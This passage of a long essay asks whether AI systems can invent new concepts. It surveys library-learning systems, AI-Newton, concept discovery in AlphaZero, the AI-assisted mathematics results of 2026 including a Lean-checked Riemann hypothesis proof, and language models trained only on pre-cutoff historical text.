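A modern approach called library learning lets the language grow as a system solves problems. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that starts with a small programming language and a collection of tasks, many of them specified by examples of inputs and outputs. It repeats three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks.
2. It looks for parts that recur in those programs. If naming a part makes the programs shorter overall, even after counting the length of the new definition, the part becomes a new command.
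3. It trains a neural network to guess which commands a task will need, using both the solved tasks and practice problems that the system makes up.

The next search uses the larger language and the better guesses. Naming parts can save a lot of work. Suppose a language has 20 commands and a task needs 12 of them in the right order. There are about 4 quadrillion sequences of that length. But suppose the solution is one four-command routine used three times. The routine can first be found by solving an easier task that needs it only once, which takes at most 160,000 tries. With the routine added as a 21st command, the harder task can be solved in three commands, and there are only 9,261 sequences of that length.

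In one test, the system's tasks were 60 laws and formulas from physics. Starting from arithmetic and general list operations, it built commands for working with vectors, and then a general inverse-square law that covers both gravity and electric force. It therefore found a useful similarity between laws, although people had selected the laws and generated the data from them.

DreamCoder deals with AM's problem directly, because each new command shortens the programs that use it. Every command it adds can still be defined in the original language, and it can find a new command only if some of the tasks are easy enough to solve without that command. Whoever chooses the tasks is therefore partly teaching the system, much as presenting evidence in a good order helped people learn compound rules.

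### AI-Newton

In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) combined BACON's hidden properties with a growing vocabulary. They gave their system 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes, including collisions, swinging weights and planets. The data were positions, lengths and times, with random measurement errors. The system could use arithmetic, powers and rates of change, and its input identified the balls and springs.

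In each round, the system picks an experiment and a few concepts and looks for a combination that stays constant or equals zero. If it finds one, it may turn the combination into a new concept. For example, it can define the mass of a ball by hanging it from a particular spring and measuring how far the spring stretches. It then uses this mass for the ball in all other experiments.

The system can also repair a law that fails. When balls collide, the sum of their masses times their squared speeds stays constant, but this is no longer true once a spring is attached. The system therefore looks for a simple extra term that would make the total constant again, and finds

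Σ mᵢvᵢ² + Σ kⱼ(ΔLⱼ)²,

where m is the mass of a ball, v its speed, k the stiffness of a spring and ΔL the distance it has stretched. This is the usual formula for energy multiplied by two, and the second term amounts to a new concept, elastic energy. Extra terms can rescue almost any law, much as astronomers tried to rescue Newton's theory with the planet Vulcan. The repair is convincing here because the same term works in many experiments.

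In runs of up to 1,200 rounds, the system formed about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average. The concepts included velocity, acceleration, mass, spring stiffness, momentum and several kinds of energy. The laws included Newton's second law, his law of gravitation and the conservation of energy.

Fang and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the system had no prior physical knowledge. They gave it templates for concepts, including one for a permanent property that a standard experiment measures and every other experiment can use. A learner with that template already has much of the idea behind mass. The simulations also obeyed Newton's laws, so there was a simple and exact answer to find.

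The system's treatment of mass shows another limitation. In some runs it measured gravitational mass, by how far a ball stretched a hanging spring, and in others inertial mass, by how fast the ball bounced on one. The system can recognise that the two are numerically equal, and it then keeps only one. This saves space, but it treats the equality as duplication, whereas Einstein thought it needed an explanation.

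### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its network still came to represent many human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have.

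The network turns each chess position into a long list of internal numbers, z. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the space of these numbers, so that v·z measures how strongly a position shows the concept. They picked positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it disagreed about the best move. For each one, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with sequences that it considered and rejected. They then solved

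minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t,

where z⁺ comes from the preferred sequence, z⁻ comes from a rejected one, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries. Keeping this sum small favours a direction that uses few of the network's numbers. A v made up entirely of zeros would also satisfy the condition, so it has to be excluded. For plans that prevent something from happening, the inequality runs the other way.

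This produced many candidate directions. To find out which represented teachable concepts, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if this training helped more than the same amount of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage, including the requirement that the early version not already know the concept, eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

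To test for novelty, Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games. They kept a direction only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activity on AlphaZero's games than from the activity on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

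*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names the four grandmasters who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any description of the concepts, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

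| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, this mix of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than the reported error suggests.

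A bigger problem is that no grandmasters studied random positions as a control group. The early version of AlphaZero learned more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones, but the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it is less likely with players who routinely look for such moves.

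### Concepts, or just good moves?

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. This grandmaster's score improved from zero to two out of four puzzles.

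The two plans have nothing obvious in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces, but they admit that this may not capture it fully. Chess players already knew each element but were surprised by the combination. A sceptic could say that AlphaZero found good moves and people then looked for an idea behind them.

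AlphaZero probably had implicit concepts rather than a list of unrelated good moves. The best evidence is the teachability test, in which training an early version of AlphaZero on one concept's positions helped it more than training it on random ones. A list of unrelated moves shouldn't help a player much in new positions. The researchers made the concepts partly explicit by selecting examples, and chess players could learn a category from these without a definition, as a child learns to tell ducks from geese.

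But the study doesn't show that people learned the same category. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so nobody could check whether two players who had learned the same one would sort new positions the same way. Go players have had longer to learn from AI, but Michelle Kim reports in *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* that top players still haven't worked out the general principles behind its moves. One professional describes developing "a gut feeling" instead. So getting better by studying a machine's moves is weak evidence that a new concept has become explicit.

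### Which sciences offer cheap, exact feedback?

The five systems worked in very different areas, but each could test its ideas quickly, cheaply and often.

| System | Supplied by people | Source of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AM | Concepts, rules, scores for interest | Calculations on examples |
| BACON | Tables of chosen measurements | Whether a combination is constant |
| DreamCoder | Tasks, a basic language | Running each program |
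| AI-Newton | Simulated experiments, templates | Agreement with the simulated data |
| AlphaZero | The rules of the game | Who wins |

AM could quickly check whether a conjecture held for its examples, but it relied entirely on Lenat's rules to assess whether a concept was worth having. AlphaZero needed no separate score for interest, because helping it win was enough to make an idea useful. This may partly explain why AlphaZero kept improving far beyond human play while AM stopped producing good concepts, though AlphaZero also had far more computing power.

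Similar feedback is available in computer science when the goal is a faster or shorter program. Proof checkers provide it for mathematical proofs, but they don't solve AM's problem of choosing which definitions to study.

Simulations in physics and chemistry can let an agent form concepts without human text. In a simulation of billions of colliding molecules, an agent could discover temperature and pressure as useful summaries of what the molecules do, without anyone programming them in. It could learn something new about complicated systems this way. However, a simulation can't show that the laws it is built on need replacing.

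Automated laboratories can supply facts that no programmer put in, but far more slowly than simulated games can. The original AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in about nine hours. A laboratory with 1,000 machines, each completing one experiment an hour, would need five years to run that many experiments. Chemists who want a brighter dye or a stronger alloy have a clear number to improve, so they may need far fewer attempts. In medicine, a single trial can take years, and patients differ in ways that nobody has measured.

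Geologists and evolutionary biologists can't repeat past events, so they often have to judge a new concept by how well it explains scattered evidence, such as fossils, living species and the places where they are found. None of the five systems had a score that measured how well a concept explained evidence of this kind.

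## What the AI mathematics of 2026 shows about new concepts

The AI systems that did mathematics in 2026 had advantages over early discovery programs such as AM, because they had learned from most of the published literature and a proof checker could confirm whether a finished argument was correct. Between May and November, the 2026 systems settled several problems that had been open for decades and one open since 1859. Experts had expected some of these problems to require new mathematics, so the proofs are good evidence of how much can be proved with existing concepts.

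*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes a March interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao said he was "pretty sure" that the Riemann hypothesis would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. A new connection, unlike a new type of mathematics, can be made entirely from old concepts.

### May: points one unit apart

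In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero.

The best arrangement he knew was a square grid. A step of x across and y up on the grid has length √N if x² + y² = N. There are 8 such steps for N = 5, 16 for N = 65 and 32 for N = 1,105. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √N gives all these steps length 1. The number of steps doubles each time N is multiplied by a new prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, as in 65 = 5 × 13 and 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17. But these primes keep getting larger, so the grid has to grow ever faster to fit the longer steps, and the gain never amounts to a fixed power of n.

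Number theorists treat the grid point (x, y) as the number x + yi, where i is the square root of −1. Such numbers belong to a number field, which is formed by adding the solutions of an equation to the ordinary fractions. OpenAI's model used larger number fields and let the field grow with the number of points, n. In a larger field, a small prime can split into many factors, so the number of possible steps can grow without requiring ever larger primes. According to the essayist Alberto (2026), OpenAI reported an infinite family of arrangements that improves on the old ones by a fixed power of n.

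Mathematicians have studied number fields since the nineteenth century. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, an essay from August 2026, argues that an expert in algebraic number theory who had looked for a counterexample would probably have found one. But most people thought the conjecture was true and tried to prove it, and nobody with the right expertise had a reason to work on it. On this account, mathematicians already had the vocabulary they needed but had not given the problem enough attention. The mathematician Thomas Bloom similarly wrote that AI was helping people to "more fully explore the cathedral of mathematics" they had already built.

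The economist Sendhil Mullainathan sees small new abstractions in the result. The growing field is a reasonable candidate for one, because it varies something that Erdős's grid kept fixed. It is a definable concept, since any number theorist could have defined it in existing terms.

### August: zeros on the critical line

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and the values of s where the function is zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all these zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on the critical line, where the real part of s is ½.

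Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros are on the critical line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that an unreleased version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all of these zeros are on the line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work.

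According to Anthropic's account of the session, the written instructions for each copy required a control case, a relative of the zeta function for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false. If an argument for the hypothesis works equally well on the control, it must contain a mistake.

James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem "was in need of a new real idea," and he thought the result seemed to provide one. But he saw no way for this kind of approach to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros are on the line would allow vanishingly rare exceptions.

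The 67.2% figure is a clue to what kind of idea it was. In a 1974 lecture, Hugh Montgomery reported that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, at least 67.25% of the zeros are simple, meaning that each counts only once. The August paper, by Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, is about zeros that are both simple and on the line, and it doesn't assume the hypothesis. The close match suggests that Claude found a way to remove an assumption from an old method. That could require a very original idea without introducing a new concept.

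Other mathematicians quickly took up the result. Three weeks after the announcement, Youness Lamzouri explained it in a special talk at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof that Lamzouri posted in September and an October paper by Knausgård that raises the figure to 67.35%. An expert who can find a second proof within weeks probably didn't have to learn a new set of concepts first.

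### October: a strip without zeros

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker statement that, for some number θ below 1, no zero has a real part greater than θ. Previously, mathematicians could only rule out zeros in a region that narrows as the imaginary part of s increases.

OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on 6 October, as one of 377 results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but that this one relies on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

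This is the clearest of the year's cases because experts expected new concepts, then worked through the proof and found none. Dunn and Radziwiłł pioneered some of the techniques the proof relies on, so they are well placed to recognise what is old in it. Their familiarity with those techniques may also lead them to underrate what the proof adds, but a new theory would be hard to miss.

### November: the Riemann hypothesis

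On 20 November Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) gives the proof's size as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note instead of a paper. A day after the release, two organisations that support Lean certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

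*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. For the estimate, the proof shows that a weighted sum over the primes up to x, minus its expected value, stays below roughly √x throughout certain long ranges. A zero to the right of the critical line would eventually make this difference larger, so there can't be one. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, one on each side, so there are none to the left either.

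Alpöge's plan for the estimate was to adapt a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution of the equation. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero of multiplicity M at each of N solutions, then

N × M ≤ D.

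With degree 1,000 and tenfold zeros, for example, there can be at most 100 solutions.

This is hard to copy for ordinary whole numbers, because repeated zeros show up in a polynomial's derivatives and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. As a substitute, the proof uses theta lifts, a standard operation that turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain supplies a little of the missing multiplicity. Claude suggested using a chain of about √X lifts for the primes up to X, or about 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million.

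As in May, the decisive step was therefore to let the size of a familiar construction grow with the problem, which made the construction powerful. Such a step is easy to state in existing terms but very hard to think of, partly because nobody would expect a chain of 1,000 lifts to be manageable.

It is also hard to say whether Alpöge or Claude thought of the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge proposed imitating Stepanov, and Claude supplied the long chain of steps and much of the technical skill. If a new concept emerges from this proof, it will be weak evidence about what a model can invent without an expert.

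### Are there new definitions in the proof?

The Riemann proof can't add to what the language of Lean can express. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Every term that Claude introduced must therefore be built from those axioms and Lean's own rules, as in any other proof that depends only on them. So the useful question is whether the proof contains definable concepts worth keeping.

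The proof's length doesn't show whether it contains new concepts. Rubinstein's check covered 1,484,729 declarations, the definitions and theorems that the final results depend on, and hardly any of them could be important concepts. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version about 150 times shorter. Better definitions may account for some of the reduction, but deleting repetition also shortens a proof. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026) traces individual declarations across three versions of the code. A definition that survives a complete rewrite is more likely to be useful, though perhaps only for this theorem.

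The versions written for people are more informative. Rubinstein's own 265-page guide, a working draft, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements that it doesn't prove outright. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) goes further, in an account of more than 550 pages that follows Sernau's arrangement. It relies only on results from the existing mathematical literature and doesn't use the Lean code. If the account is complete, a number theorist could in principle have written it using only theory the field already had.

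Most of Liu's chapter titles name standard objects, such as theta lifts, Hecke operators and Galois representations. A few name objects that seem to have been built for this proof, including a "measured theta tensor" and a "gluing operator". These are new definitions of the kind any long proof contains. Readers can't yet tell whether any will be useful elsewhere.

The best candidate for a reusable concept is the long chain of theta lifts. Liu refers to the "Alpöge construction", so the idea already has a name. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) reorganises the argument around averages taken at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. It does not derive the crucial arithmetic bound, but it also uses repeated theta lifts. Since people have kept this idea through several attempts to simplify the proof, it is probably more than a by-product of how a machine wrote it.

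So far, however, these papers use the chain only for the Riemann hypothesis and its close relatives. Two weeks is little time to find other uses, and mathematicians took much longer to find uses for graphs beyond the bridges of Königsberg. They are interested in the proof. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre when Jack Thorne spoke about it in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

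### Original ideas, familiar frameworks

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* sorted the results known in August into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Anthropic's model Fable found the main counterexample in July. It disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial map can undo another. Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that brute force alone had located it, so something like intuition must have guided the search. But a counterexample belongs to a class of objects that mathematicians have already defined, so finding one requires no new concept.

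The essay concluded that no AI had yet developed "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem. Noam Brown of OpenAI similarly said that the company's model Astra wasn't "building new branches of mathematics" or posing interesting conjectures.

Other mathematicians were more impressed. One whom Alberto quotes on the May result thought it showed that AI could have "original ingenious ideas". Andrew Sutherland of MIT saw further evidence in August that AI could do interesting research as well as solve the specific problems people give it. These judgements and Maynard's "new real idea" are compatible with the essay's point about a missing framework, because a person can have an original idea for a proof without creating a framework. Most good mathematicians have such ideas but never create a framework in their whole careers.

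The later results don't seem to have overturned the essay's conclusion, and Quanta's report on the October proof is consistent with it. Torres reports that after the November proof, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Héctor Pasten and Carlo Pagano discussed what the proof's new ideas might make possible, but Williams thought it was too early to say whether any of its ideas would help in other areas.

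In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. By his measure, the Riemann proof covers 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps connect different fields, both the highest figures of the five. This fits the second half of Tao's prediction, about new connections. But Zador isn't a mathematician, and he assigned steps to fields automatically, largely from the names of files and results. A formal proof may also cover more fields simply because it has to build more of its own background.

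The essay's more reassuring claims now look wrong. It described AI's results as "relatively low-hanging fruit" and AI models as nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians. But the Riemann hypothesis is not low-hanging fruit, and by November the lack of a new framework no longer implied that AI couldn't solve the hardest problems.

### What recombination can and can't show

The year's results show that fewer famous problems need new concepts than many experts believed. This weakens Asvin G.'s argument that some problems are practically unsolvable in the vocabulary in which they arise. Such problems may still exist, but the Riemann hypothesis seemed an obvious example and turned out not to need a new theory. When experts say that a problem requires new concepts, they may only mean that they have run out of ideas for using existing ones.

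These results are subject to a selection effect, though, because companies announce the problems their models solve. Brown acknowledged in August that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success. If current systems can't form new concepts, the problems that need them will be among the failures. Without a list of those failures, nobody can estimate what share of hard problems needs new concepts.

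The lack of new concepts in the four results is also only weak evidence that the systems can't form them. Suppose a system with this ability would use it in one out of five major proofs. It would still produce four in a row without a new concept about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), while a system without the ability would do so every time. The four results would then raise the odds that the ability is missing by a factor of only about 2.4. One in five is a guess, and the evidence is even weaker if proofs need new concepts less often.

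The tasks also gave the systems little reason to invent concepts, because success meant proving or refuting a precise statement in existing terms. Mathematicians often introduce concepts for other purposes, such as explaining why several theorems are true or making better questions possible, and none of the four results came from work with such a purpose.

Tao has pointed out that AI draws on centuries of settled definitions. The May result, for example, depends on the definition of an ideal. It uses larger number fields because primes split into factors there, but in many number fields a number can be fully factored in more than one way. Among the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are integers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be broken down further. In the 1840s Ernst Kummer introduced "ideal numbers", which behaved like the missing prime factors,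 to solve this problem. In 1871 Richard Dedekind replaced them with ideals, which are certain sets of numbers in the field. Factorisation into prime ideals is always unique.

OpenAI's model could use this theory because it is in every textbook on the subject. Other sciences have far fewer definitions that everyone accepts, so success in mathematics may not carry over to them. We also don't know whether a model that uses ideals expertly in 2026 could have invented them from the mathematics of 1840.

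## Models trained only on old text

A rediscovery test could show whether a model can invent a concept such as Dedekind's ideals. Researchers train a historical-cutoff model, a language model whose training text stops at a chosen date, in this case before the concept existed. They then give it the problems of the time and see whether it arrives at the concept. They need the cutoff because a model that has read about a discovery can recall it.

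Two easier substitutes don't work well. One is to tell a modern model to behave as if it were, say, 1911. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, point out that this doesn't reliably remove what the model knows about later events. The other is to disguise the problem by replacing meaningful names with arbitrary labels. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test using five episodes, three from history and two constructed by the researchers. An open model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted existing theory. It was right 87% of the time with meaningful names, but with arbitrary labels it was right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing.

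The model still got relativity right every time, because the factor 1/√(1 − v²) identifies the theory whatever the symbols are called. Its accuracy on the constructed episodes, which it can't have read about, also fell, from 83% to 25%. Part of the overall drop therefore came from the problems being harder without meaningful words, not from the model losing access to memories.

### Choosing the cutoff and the rules

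At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed training a language model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity. According to 张, Hassabis regards this as a test for general AI.

The cutoff year determines which discoveries a model would have to make itself. Einstein published the equivalence principle in his 1907 review and a calculation of how much gravity bends light in 1911. A model trained on everything printed by the end of 1911 could learn both. It would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of spacetime and find the field equations, but it would not need to come up with the equivalence principle, the step that Zahavy considers impossible for a language model. A cutoff at the end of 1906 would test that step. A cutoff at the start of 1905 would test whether a model could give up the idea of a true time,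 as Einstein did and Poincaré did not. Running the test at several cutoffs would show which steps a model fails to make.

In the Einstein Test, a more detailed protocol from 2026, experts choose a breakthrough and collect what people knew before it. They then describe the unsolved problems of the time, without hinting at which facts turned out to matter. The system can request experiments, and human assistants supply the results of any that scientists of the period could have done. If a requested experiment was not feasible at the time, the system can design another approach for the assistants to carry out. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

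Access to experiments makes the protocol fairer to concepts like oxygen, which depended on new measurements. The pass mark is less satisfactory. Examiners can compare the equations of general relativity, but natural selection had none in 1838. Nordström's theory of gravity would fail because its predictions were wrong, although an examiner interested in new concepts would want to give it some credit because it turned out to describe a curved spacetime.

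The protocol also has a prospective part, in which a system that has passed the historical test receives all current knowledge and has to produce a new breakthrough. The proposal treats past success as a sign of future success. That seems reasonable up to a point, but in the historical test somebody has already picked an important, solvable problem. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that the critical skill AI still lacks in physics is posing the right questions or inventing the right principles. A historical test that starts by describing the problem does much of the work of posing the question for the system.

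### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, tried to get a model called Machina Mirabilis to arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. The model has 3.29 billion parameters, and its base version was trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes the later training stages for one version. Hla continued the training on physics texts, fine-tuned the model for physics, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks where the model had to reason about why nineteenth-century physics could not explain observations such as the photoelectric effect, the spectrum of hot bodies and radioactive decay.

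In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, whereas light of a higher frequency does. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light delivers its energy in packets of size hν, so that an electron leaves with at most

E = hν − W,

where W is the energy it needs to escape from the metal. One of the model's best answers was that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses. 张 describes this as close to the idea of light quanta, but adds that nothing came of it. The model failed in most cases, and usually just imitated the way old texts talk about physics.

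The answer about pulses is weaker evidence than it looks. In the late 1890s George Stokes explained X-rays as irregular pulses in the ether, and many older books discuss Newton's theory that light consists of particles. The model could have picked up the idea from either. Einstein's concept also tied the energy of each packet to the frequency, so light with a frequency below W/h releases no electrons, however bright it is. A model that writes "pulses" but can't work this out has at best a placeholder for Einstein's concept.

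It is hard to say how often the model failed, because 张 gives no count and the model card lists a physics score of 0.58 for this version without stating the scale. The card lists a later version, the eleventh, as the best performer.

Hla also built *GPT-1905*, a model of the same size and design trained on about 40 billion tokens of pre-1905 text. Its training text covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity or the photon. Comparing the two models on the same problems might show how much the extra years of physics help, although GPT-1905 was also trained on nearly twice as much text.

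### A model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. It compares this model with a "modern twin" that has the same design and was trained with the same amount of computing power, but on web pages. The twin did better on standard tests. Removing questions that made no sense from the perspective of 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

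To study forecasting, the team took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how surprising each one was to talkie:

surprise = −log₂ p(description) / (length in bytes),

where p is the probability that the model gives to that exact wording. Surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This measure mixes foresight with vocabulary. A report of the Moon landing contains names and terms that nobody used in 1930, so it would surprise even a model that expected people to reach the Moon.

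Talkie's explicit predictions are unimpressive. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it predicts that Europe will have a billion inhabitants in 2026 and that steamships will link London and New York in ten days. The liner *Bremen* crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929, so the steamship forecast was already out of date when talkie's training text ended.

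The programming test bears more directly on whether models can invent new concepts, because digital computers did not exist in 1930. The team showed models a few example programs in Python and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. In one success, the model saw a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet and wrote the function that reverses it by copying the first and changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were single simple lines or small changes to the examples, though results improved slowly with model size. The model had learned to use a few symbols of an unfamiliar language, but the idea of reversing an operation was already known in 1930.

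Levine and colleagues have also suggested asking historical-cutoff models to come up with later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for photocopying. Only Turing's paper would be a good test of concept formation, since the two patents are mainly engineering. Turing's imaginary machine can be described in the mathematics of 1930, but it gave mathematicians an exact meaning for "calculation by following rules".

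### Text from after the cutoff

The most obvious threat to these experiments is leakage, where information about the answer reaches the model through its training data, prompts or graders. Talkie's developers filtered their corpus with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but some later text got through. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, yet The Decoder reports that its answers also describe a second world war as unlikely. A leaked fact can therefore affect one answer and not another, so researchers can't rule out leakage of relativity just by asking a model about it.

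*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage by asking several historical models about famous events. Under the looser of two scoring rules, one of them, talkie, showed knowledge of 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of events after it (about nine of 1,025). The leakage rate is low, but a single page explaining relativity in the training data could spoil a rediscovery test, and the questions were about famous events in general, not physics.

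Luo and colleagues also traced two leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM, to likely sources. In one, an early version described the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, even though its corpus was supposed to end in 1913. The likely source was the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The library data they relied on can date every volume of a series by the year the series started. This is especially worrying for science because scientific journals are also long-running series. *Annalen der Physik*, for example, began in 1799 and published Einstein's full account of general relativity in 1916. The same dating error could put that volume in the training data for a model with a 1911 cutoff.

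The opposite problem is that the last years before a cutoff may be thinly covered. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose measured cutoff is gradual. The court chronicles that make up much of its later material stop in 1820, because historians did not compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856. Thin coverage could also affect a 1911 model, which would depend heavily on a few recent years of physics. Most of the important papers were in German, and the main account of the mathematics that Grossmann found for Einstein was in French. An English-language model might fail simply because it had read hardly any of this.

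Collections in other languages are growing but still small. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a Polish corpus of 6.7 billion tokens from 1800 to 1918 and models with up to 349 million parameters. The computing cost about $104 in total.

### Help from the present

Even with a clean corpus, a test's prompt can give away the answer. Hla's prompts included the lift thought experiment, which contains most of the equivalence principle. A success with this prompt would not have refuted *LLMs can't jump*, because Zahavy doubts only that a model could come up with such assumptions itself. A fairer prompt would include only the observation that all bodies fall at the same rate.

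A prompt can also give too much away by including only the important observations. Physicists of the time had to pick these out from many other puzzles, some of which led nowhere. In 1903, for instance, French physicists reported N-rays, a new kind of radiation that turned out not to exist. A good prompt for a 1905 model would include N-rays alongside the photoelectric effect.

Modern models that help train a historical model can leak modern knowledge into it. Talkie's developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and its average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. They then fine-tuned it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in numbered lists, like a modern website. Each preference between two answers carries very little information, but thousands could push a model towards modern views on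 any subject the prompts cover. A grader that knows twentieth-century physics and rewards answers closer to it works like the bell in Rule and Piantadosi's word-processor example. Levine and colleagues hope to use historical models as judges in future.

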